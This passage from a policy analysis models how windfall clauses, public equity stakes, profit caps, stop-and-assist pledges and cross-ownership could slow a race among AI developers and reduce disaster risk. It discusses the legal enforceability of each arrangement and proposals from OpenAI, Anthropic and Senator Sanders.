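up to a maximum of 1, where the lead is the gap in capability between the top two developers. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The rival could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2. But it can also expect 0.2 from losing, which is half of 0.4, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the rival could win with a safety of almost 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it could expect from losing.

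The lead depends on the capabilities the developers happen to draw. With two developers, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5, the average chance of disaster is about 23%. Each developer wins half the time, so its expected payoff is the average of 1 for winning and 0.5 for losing, multiplied by the 77% chance of avoiding disaster, or about 0.58.

Now suppose both developers promise half the windfall to a cause with a "donation enmity" of 0.3, meaning that donating it all would be 30% as bad as a disaster. The winner keeps half, worth 0.5, and values the donated half at 0.35, for a total of 0.85. The loser values the winner's half at 0.25 and the donated half at 0.35, for a total of 0.60. The loser's payoff is now about 71% of the winner's, up from 50%, so enmity has in effect fallen from 0.5 to about 0.29.

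A developer that leads by 0.2 can therefore raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.68 without tempting its rival to overtake. Over all possible leads, the chance of disaster falls to about 14%, and each developer's expected payoff rises to about 0.62. The winner gives away half its windfall, but both developers gain more from the lower risk than they lose from the gift.

The table applies Bova and colleagues' formulas to other promises.

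| Share promised | Donation enmity | Chance of disaster | Each developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 21% | 0.59 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 19% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 14% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 16% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 23% | 0.29 |

If the developers promise to donate the whole windfall, neither cares which of them wins, so neither cuts safety. If they like the recipients less, with a donation enmity of 0.5, promising half of it still lowers the risk to 16%. But each developer's expected payoff falls below 0.58, so neither would want to sign.

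In the last row, the developers find the gift as bad as a disaster, so giving away half of the winnings is the same to them as losing it. The winner's payoff falls from 1 to 0.5 and the loser's from 0.5 to 0.25, but the chance of disaster doesn't change. In this model, a developer that moves faster runs a higher risk of losing its payoff. When both payoffs halve, it has half as much to gain by overtaking and half as much to lose in a disaster, so it takes the same risk as before.

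When developers must spend more money to go faster, halving both payoffs halves their spending, because the cost of research stays the same. A donation that no developer values could therefore reduce spending on a race without making it safer.

Signing a windfall clause helps developers more when the race is more dangerous. With five developers and the other numbers unchanged, the chance of disaster is 45% without a clause and 30% if they promise half of the windfall. Each developer's expected payoff rises from 0.33 to 0.45, a bigger gain than with two developers. Bova and colleagues still advise against making a race more dangerous to encourage signing, because the negotiations might fail.

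The result agrees with Gan's model, where a smaller prize also lowered the chance of catastrophe. But the size of the reduction depends on developers promising much more than they would in O'Keefe and colleagues' table. If they promise a tenth of the windfall, roughly what the table's $5 trillion company would give, the risk falls only from 23% to 21%.

Bova and colleagues' model also takes each developer's capability as given, but a real developer that promised its whole windfall would struggle to raise money for research, so it might never compete. The model assumes too that developers know how much safety work they need and that a disaster would hurt them all equally. A developer that underestimated the danger would see less benefit in signing.

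### Investors who prefer companies that have not signed

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors would move their money to companies offering higher returns. Under the spending formula, if only one of two racers promises outsiders 25 of its prize of 100, it spends about 18 and its rival spends about 24. The promise slows the race a little, but it lowers the chance that the company willing to share will win from 50% to 43%.

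If the company that signed promised the 25 to its rival, the two would still have equal chances of winning. The company would gain 75 by winning. The rival would gain 100 by winning but give up the 25 it would receive for losing, so it would also be 75 better off. Each would therefore spend 18.75. But the company that signed could expect a profit of about 19, compared with 44 for its rival, so investors would still have a strong reason to prefer the rival.

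O'Keefe and colleagues suggest promising shares instead of cash, perhaps by giving the recipients bonds that turn into shares if the company earns a windfall. The company could still raise money by issuing new shares whose holders receive their returns from the windfall before the recipients get anything. This would make the company easier to finance but would also undo much of the effect on the race, because the promise gives investors who fund the next round of research no reason to spend less if they get the full return on it.

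### Making the winner pay

Once a developer has won, it gains nothing by paying what it promised. If its rivals expect it to break the promise, the clause won't affect how they race. In Bova and colleagues' model, a promise of half the windfall with an even chance of being kept has the same effect as a promise of a quarter that is certain to be kept. The risk of disaster is then 19%, compared with 14% if the developer were certain to pay the half.

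O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise would bind an American company. US courts often enforce promises to charities, particularly when the charity or someone else has relied on them. The recipients could strengthen their case by agreeing to do something in return, such as setting up the programmes that will spend the money. Small payments at lower profit levels would also help, as evidence that the company meant to be bound.

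A promise made in Britain may be weaker. English courts usually award money for a broken contract instead of ordering a company to carry it out. They base the amount partly on how likely the lost gain was, and award nothing if it was merely speculative. If a developer breaks its promise years before its technology succeeds, a judge might consider the windfall too speculative to compensate. *England & Wales & Windfalls* likewise warns that differences between English law and that of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, could make the clause difficult to enforce in the UK.

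The contract's drafters could ask a panel of experts to value any losses, but a developer might insist on experts who doubt a windfall will ever happen. A promise of shares may work better, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something the recipient can't buy elsewhere, and they sometimes treat shares this way. Public equity funds avoid part of the problem by owning shares from the start.

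A developer might also try to move its profits beyond the clause's reach. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earned them. They are not very worried about a developer selling its technology to a company that hasn't signed, because the sale price would count as profit. That reasoning holds if the developer sells at full value after the technology has succeeded. But a developer could sell an unproven system earlier for a price too low to trigger the clause, and if the buyer acted in good faith, a court might be unable to undo the sale.

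The hardest case is a winner so powerful that it can ignore the courts. A company earning several per cent of world output could pay for endless litigation, or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts in countries with strong legal institutions, making the company pay the recipients' legal fees, and giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures might help if the company still obeys judgments, but would do little otherwise. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the clause can't guarantee the rule of law by itself.

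### Drafting a clause to slow a race

A clause meant to slow a race should name its recipients before anyone knows who will win, and every developer should name the same ones. This is Larks's own remedy for the problem of the chief executive. Larks considers several options, including equal cash payments to everyone in the world and payments to the US government or the United Nations, and finds none ideal. Cash payments leave a winner the least room for influence, but they could be hard to deliver. Paying the investors in every leading developer would further reduce the incentive to race, because the losers would share in the windfall, but Larks thinks it would probably break competition law.

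The developers must also like the recipients enough to sign the clause. With two developers and the numbers in the worked example, they would promise the entire windfall only if their donation enmity was below about 0.42. With five developers, the limit rises to about 0.67, and they would accept a cause they liked less than a rival's victory because the race without the clause would be so dangerous.

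Tax also affects what a developer can safely promise. O'Keefe and colleagues measure profit before tax, and US companies can usually deduct donations only up to 10% of their taxable income. Larks notes that if a government sharply raised taxes on AI profits, the tax and the clause together could take more than the company earned. At a tax rate of 55% with no deduction, a company in the top bracket would owe $105 on each extra $100 of profit, with $55 going to tax and $50 to the clause. Larks suggests basing the payments on profit after tax instead.

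To deal with companies that refuse to sign, Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. A developer could then sign without fear of falling behind a rival that hadn't. In the worked example, a developer that didn't sign would expect 0.58 instead of 0.62, so it would have no reason to refuse. But a single developer that disliked the recipients, or didn't believe in the danger, could block the clause. The contract would also have to define who counts as a competitor and specify what happens when a new one appears.

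O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign windfall clauses early. A company with a clear prospect of a windfall has more to lose by signing, and its directors would find it harder to justify the promise to shareholders. Delaware courts require corporate gifts to be reasonable, and use the 10% limit on tax deductions for such gifts as a guide. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small, which later brought in over $5.3 billion. Shareholders would also normally have only three years from the signing to sue, so if a company signed early enough, that period would end before it owed much.

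Bova and colleagues find that a windfall clause is often easier to agree on later, when the developers know who is ahead, because they can make the promise just large enough. With a lead of 0.2 and a donation enmity of 0.3, promising 68% of the windfall makes the leader fully safe and raises its expected payoff from 0.4 to about 0.8. Bova and colleagues still recommend preparing a clause soon, since negotiations take time and safety research may need an early start.

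By the paper's own formulas, a leader in the worked example whose lead is above 0.425 would be better off without the promise, because the leader could be safe, or nearly so, without giving anything away. Two developers end up that far apart about 62% of the time. This is less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that developers who sign early would rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead.

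If such leaders could withdraw from the clause before the race ended, the intended recipients would lose a lot of money, but the chance of disaster would rise by less than half a percentage point because these leaders are already careful. If the winner could withdraw after the race, its rivals would expect it to keep everything, and the chance of disaster would return to 23%.

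## Public stakes, shared ownership and pledges to stop competing

Before any windfall arrives, a developer can give shares to the public, let rivals own part of it, or promise to leave the race if a safer project is about to win. Such an arrangement can slow a race only if it narrows the gap between the winner's and losers' prizes, covers all the leading developers, and binds the winner even when it would rather keep everything. Most proposals from companies and politicians were meant instead to spread the wealth from AI.

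| Arrangement | Main purpose | Developers covered | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund idea (April 2026) | Spread wealth | None so far | Nothing yet |
| Reported 5% stake for the US government (July 2026) | Spread wealth | OpenAI, and others only if they join | Ownership of the shares, once issued |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill (June 2026) | Spread wealth and give the public votes | Companies with over $200 million a year in AI receipts | Tax law, if Congress passes it |
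| OpenAI's profit cap (2019–2025) | Raise money but keep extreme profits for a nonprofit | OpenAI | Terms agreed with investors, since replaced |
| Promise in OpenAI's charter (2018) | Reduce racing | OpenAI | OpenAI's own judgement |

### Shares for the public

OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would own shares in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, points out that the proposal leaves open where the fund's first assets would come from. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately suggested taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory".

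In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, and Altman wanted every leading US developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would join. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

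Anthropic has been more cautious about shared ownership. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) describes the company's June framework, which sets out different policies for unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. It includes sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing only at the "unprecedented" level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also suggested funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains. These measures respond to lost jobs, and none depends on how fast a developer moves.

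Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which has not become law, goes much further. It would make each large AI company issue enough new shares to give a public fund half the company. The fund would get half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes. The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, which would allow a dividend of about $1,000 for every American.

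The bill does well on coverage. It applies to companies in data centres, chips and advanced robotics, and to developers of large models, whether or not they agree to take part. A company that handed over too few shares would owe enough extra to bring the fund's holding to 60%. A company that moved abroad but kept most of its old shareholders would generally still count as American for tax purposes. But the US government would struggle to collect shares from a Chinese developer with little business in America.

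### Who pays for the research

A passive stake, like a profit tax with fully deductible costs, does not slow research, because the holder shares a company's costs as well as its gains. Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 100, and a public fund owns 5% of each. A manager who maximises the company's value still spends 25, even if the fund owns half of each.

The result changes if the fund gets a share of the prize without paying its share of the research costs. Altman's yearly levy would do this, transferring about 22% of a company to the fund over ten years. Investors who paid for research at the start would bear the full cost but keep only 78% of a prize that arrived ten years later, so each racer would spend about 19.

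Sanders's bill would have a similar effect on companies that pay for research by selling shares. For every new share a company sold to an investor, it would have to give another to the fund for free. The private owners would then bear the whole cost of the new research but keep only half the prize.

| Arrangement, applied to both racers | Share of the prize the private owners keep | Share of the research they pay for | Each racer spends |
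|---|---|---|---|
| No public stake | 100% | 100% | 25 |
| Passive stake of 5% | 95% | 95% | 25 |
| Passive stake of 50% | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 2.5% a year in shares, prize after ten years | 78% | 100% | 19.4 |
| Sanders's bill, research paid for with new shares | 50% | 100% | 12.5 |

A company could avoid much of this by paying for research with loans or its own revenue, because the fund would then bear half the cost. Paying researchers in shares would not help, because the bill also requires a matching share for the fund whenever an employee receives one. A start-up that depends on investors would therefore slow down more than a company with large profits.

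The bill would also require AI companies to separate from every other kind of business within 90 days, which could affect the large companies more than the stake itself. Google's AI laboratories could no longer draw on its advertising profits, and Microsoft could not keep its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI while also selling office software. Developers would have to raise more of their money from outside investors, and each new share would require a matching one for the fund. The bill's stated reasons are about who owns AI's wealth, so any slowing of research would be a side effect.

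### What a public owner might do with its votes

A public owner with votes could order a company to slow down even if that cost the company money. Sanders's bill would let a seven-member commission vote the fund's shares and place representatives on company boards. The representatives could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a plan it thought reckless but might not be able to pass one of its own.

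The bill also forbids the commission from voting its shares in two competing companies in ways that coordinate how they compete. This would prevent a public owner from organising price-fixing, but it could also prevent it from slowing every company at once, which is the most useful thing such an owner could do about a race. The commission might still require the same safety tests at each company, but a common limit on research pace would be hard to defend under this wording, and one of the fund's official goals is fair competition among AI companies.

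A government may also use its stake to speed companies up. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help the company grow. The reported 5% stake in OpenAI came up while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. If a safety rule lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the government would lose about $426 million on that stake. This is very little for the US government and should not decide a serious question of public safety.

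The incentive is stronger with Sanders's fund. A 1% fall in a $7 trillion fund would cost $70 billion, and the dividend would give voters their own reason to oppose a slowdown. Kimball raises the related objection in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026) that the plan would give the government reasons to make sure AI companies never fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for a bailout, but Congress could find the money elsewhere.

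Investors might lend at lower rates to a company they expected the government to rescue. If government backing lowered the cost of research by a tenth for both racers, each would do about 28 units of research instead of 25. If only one developer had this advantage, it would also be more likely to win. Holding equal stakes in all the leading developers would keep the government from favouring one of them, though it might still prefer American developers to foreign ones.

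The nearest American precedent is the government's 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel, which it acquired in August 2025 by converting grants into shares. Forkast describes the stake as passive, meaning that the government had a financial interest in Intel but didn't run it. A later administration may want a more active role. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives are already considering how they might use such stakes after the 2028 election.

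### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

A cap of this kind can increase spending in a race. If two racers compete for a prize of 100 with no cap, each spends 25 and the winner gets back four times its spending, so a cap of 100 times would never apply. A cap of three times would increase spending, because a company that invests more may keep more. Each racer would do best to invest about 33, enough to keep the whole prize if it won. A fixed limit would work better. If the owners could keep no more than 60 of the prize, however much they had invested, each racer would spend 15.

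Even a fixed limit might fail for the same reason as a windfall clause that lets the winner choose the recipients, because OpenAI's excess profits would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled it.

In 2025 OpenAI replaced its profit cap with ordinary shares. It said a cap had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate the field, but not with many strong competitors. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and has a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Because the Foundation now shares in all the company's gains and bears its part of the costs, the new structure does not slow the race under the spending formula.

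The restructuring also made money easier to raise. The Japanese investor SoftBank had reserved the right to reduce its part of a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025, which suggests that investors saw the old structure as a drawback. The cap may therefore have limited OpenAI's spending by making the company less attractive to investors. If so, removing the cap weakened that restraint.

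The cap covered only one developer. The people it was meant to restrain were able to renegotiate it before it took effect, so a rival deciding in 2019 how hard to race could not have relied on it.

### A promise to stop and help

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warns that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promises to stop competing with a project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to success first. OpenAI would settle the details with the other project case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

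An example shows where the promise would save effort. Suppose two developers race to take the lead. If both then carry on, each spends another 20, and the leader has a 70% chance of winning a prize of 100. Being ahead is worth 50 (70 − 20) and being behind is worth 10 (30 − 20). The difference is 40, so each developer spends 10 on getting ahead, and the two spend 60 in total.

Now suppose both developers have promised that whoever falls behind will stop. The leader spends another 20 and is sure to win 100, so being ahead is worth 80 and being behind is worth nothing. Each spends 20 on getting ahead, and the total is still 60. The promise has moved the wasteful race to an earlier stage, as an early patent can. This may still be a large improvement, because haste is likely to be most dangerous in late-stage work on the most capable systems.

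If the leader also paid the other developer 20 for its help, being ahead would be worth 60 and being behind 20. Each would spend 10 on getting ahead, and the total would fall to 40. The charter leaves such terms to be agreed later, so neither side can count on them when deciding how fast to go.

A developer that alone promises to stop competing puts itself at a disadvantage. In the same example without payment, its rival has more to gain from getting ahead, and the developer's own chance of taking the lead falls from 50% to about 42%. A developer can also avoid keeping its promise by deciding that the leading project is not safe enough or not close enough to success. If three projects all seem two years away, the charter does not settle which one the developer should help.

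The Foundation could in principle make OpenAI keep its pledge to stop competing. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the Foundation has a special class of stock that gives it almost complete control over who sits on the board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term the company's articles do not define. But stopping could cost the Foundation a lot of money, since Fortune (2026) put its stake at about $260 billion if the stock market valued OpenAI at $1 trillion. No outsider has an obvious right to enforce the charter.

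Competition law could also make the promise harder to keep. OpenAI is free to give up a project on its own, but an agreement in which a rival pays it to leave the market would look like an ordinary deal to eliminate competition. Advance government approval would remove much of this risk, and might also give the leader and its helper an independent judge of whether the trigger had been met.

### When rivals own part of each other

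Suppose two companies are racing for a prize worth 100, and their owners swap a quarter of their shares. Each group of owners then has 75% of its own company and 25% of the other, so it receives 75 if its company wins and 25 if it loses. Winning is therefore worth 50 more than losing, but each group pays only 75% of its own company's research costs. This gives the owners the same incentive to spend as if they paid all of those costs and winning were worth about 67 more than losing. Each company therefore spends about 16.7.

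A promise to pay the rival a quarter of the prize would cut spending more, to 12.5 each, because the winner would still bear all its own costs. Swapping a tenth of the shares would cut spending only to about 22, and swapping 40% to about 8. At 50%, both groups would own the same thing and have no reason to race.

These figures assume that managers serve their owners' combined interests. If each manager cares only about the company they run, spending stays at 25. If the companies, rather than their owners, held a quarter of each other's shares, each would spend about 18.8.

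Some AI developers already own parts of others. Court documents reported in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights. The spending formula implies that a one-way stake of that size would reduce Google's spending from 25 to about 21 and leave Anthropic's almost unchanged. But Google's investment also gave Anthropic money to spend on research. If Anthropic could not easily have raised that money elsewhere, the stake may have sped up the race.

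Evidence from other industries suggests that common owners can reduce duplicated research when they have real influence. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor, 2023) examines drug start-ups that shared a venture capital investor. The investor tended to hold back projects at the start-up that was behind, withhold its funding or redirect its research. This is close to what a policy against racing should achieve, though abandoning a second drug can also leave patients with less choice and higher prices. Venture capital firms often own large stakes and sit on boards, so a passive fund would probably have less effect.

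In *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?*, Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer and colleagues found that common ownership of American companies was associated with less innovation where the companies sold similar products, and with more where they could use each other's technology. This fits the theory of joint research budgets, in which the effect of cooperation depends on how much knowledge leaks to rivals. AI developers sell similar products and also learn from one another, so the evidence does not settle which effect would be larger for them.

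Shared ownership weakens competition on price for the same reason it slows a race. In the earlier pricing example, two separate sellers charged about 4.7 and a monopolist charged 6. If the two sellers' owners swapped a quarter of their shares, the price would rise to 5.2.

In the US, the Clayton Act forbids buying shares in a company if doing so may substantially reduce competition, and generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two large competitors. It exempts shares bought only as an investment, but a non-voting stake can still be challenged in court. In 2005 a federal appeals court revived a case against Dairy Farmers of America, a cooperative with half-interests in two competing dairies, even though it had made one of the interests non-voting.

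A purely passive stake is the easiest to defend in court but the least likely to slow a race. If the owners use their influence to make both companies do less research, they give a regulator a reason to object. Congress could exempt a narrow agreement on dangerous research. A share swap would be an odd way to carry out that agreement, though, because the shares would keep weakening price competition long after the race ended.

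### Sharing with investors and governments abroad

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under a host government's safety rules, and that people and institutions around the world be able to buy shares in them. Foreign shareholders would have a legal claim to some of the gains, so their governments might see less need for AGI projects of their own. The plan would be quicker to set up than a new international laboratory because it relies on existing companies and property law.

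Shared ownership is limited as a way to slow a race because shares divide profits but not power. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that gets it first, with 50 in profits and 50 in military or political advantage, which stays with the host government. Two rival countries swap a quarter of the shares in their national developers. A country then gains 87.5 if it wins (37.5 in profits and 50 in power) and 12.5 if it loses. The swap therefore cuts the difference between winning and losing by a quarter, from 100 to 75. But foreign investors also pay a quarter of each country's research costs, so the two effects cancel and each country still spends 25.

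If profits were the whole prize, the same swap would cut spending to 16.7. Open investment therefore works best between countries that mainly want AGI's economic benefits, such as close allies. But it could speed up a race, because a company that can sell shares to the whole world can raise more money. Poor people and poor countries could buy few shares, and foreign owners would have little protection if the host government seized the company.

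Governments could also share benefits with countries that have no ownership stake. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) describes three things they might share: resources for building AI, such as computing power; access to AI systems; and money. The reasons it gives include spreading economic growth to more countries, helping countries make their own choices about technology, and foreign-policy aims such as winning support for common rules. Slowing a race could be one of these aims.

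The effect of sharing on a race depends heavily on what a country shares. If the winner promised 20 of its prize of 100 to the loser, the gap between winning and losing would fall to 60, and each of two countries would spend 15. If a country instead gave advanced chips to a third country, that country might enter the race, and total spending could rise from 50 to 67. Sharing access to finished systems is less likely to draw in another competitor, as long as the recipient cannot easily copy them or use them to speed up its own research.

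Benefit-sharing may be better at keeping other countries out of a race than at slowing the leaders. A third country that joined two others could expect to gain only about 11 after its research costs. If the eventual winner promised it 12 for staying out, it would gain more by accepting. The two remaining racers would then spend 44 in total, or 22 each, compared with 67 if all three raced. But the winner would have to offer the same to any other country that could credibly threaten to join, and this might encourage more countries to make that threat.

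No international court could make a country with a dominant AGI pay the loser what it had promised. If both countries in a two-country race expected the winner to pay the promised 20 only half the time, each would spend 20 instead of 15. Sharing some benefits during the race would help, because a country could see whether its rival was keeping its word while it still had time to respond. A government could, for instance, give others access to its current AI systems each year, and renew that access only if they accepted inspections and kept to a common limit on research pace.
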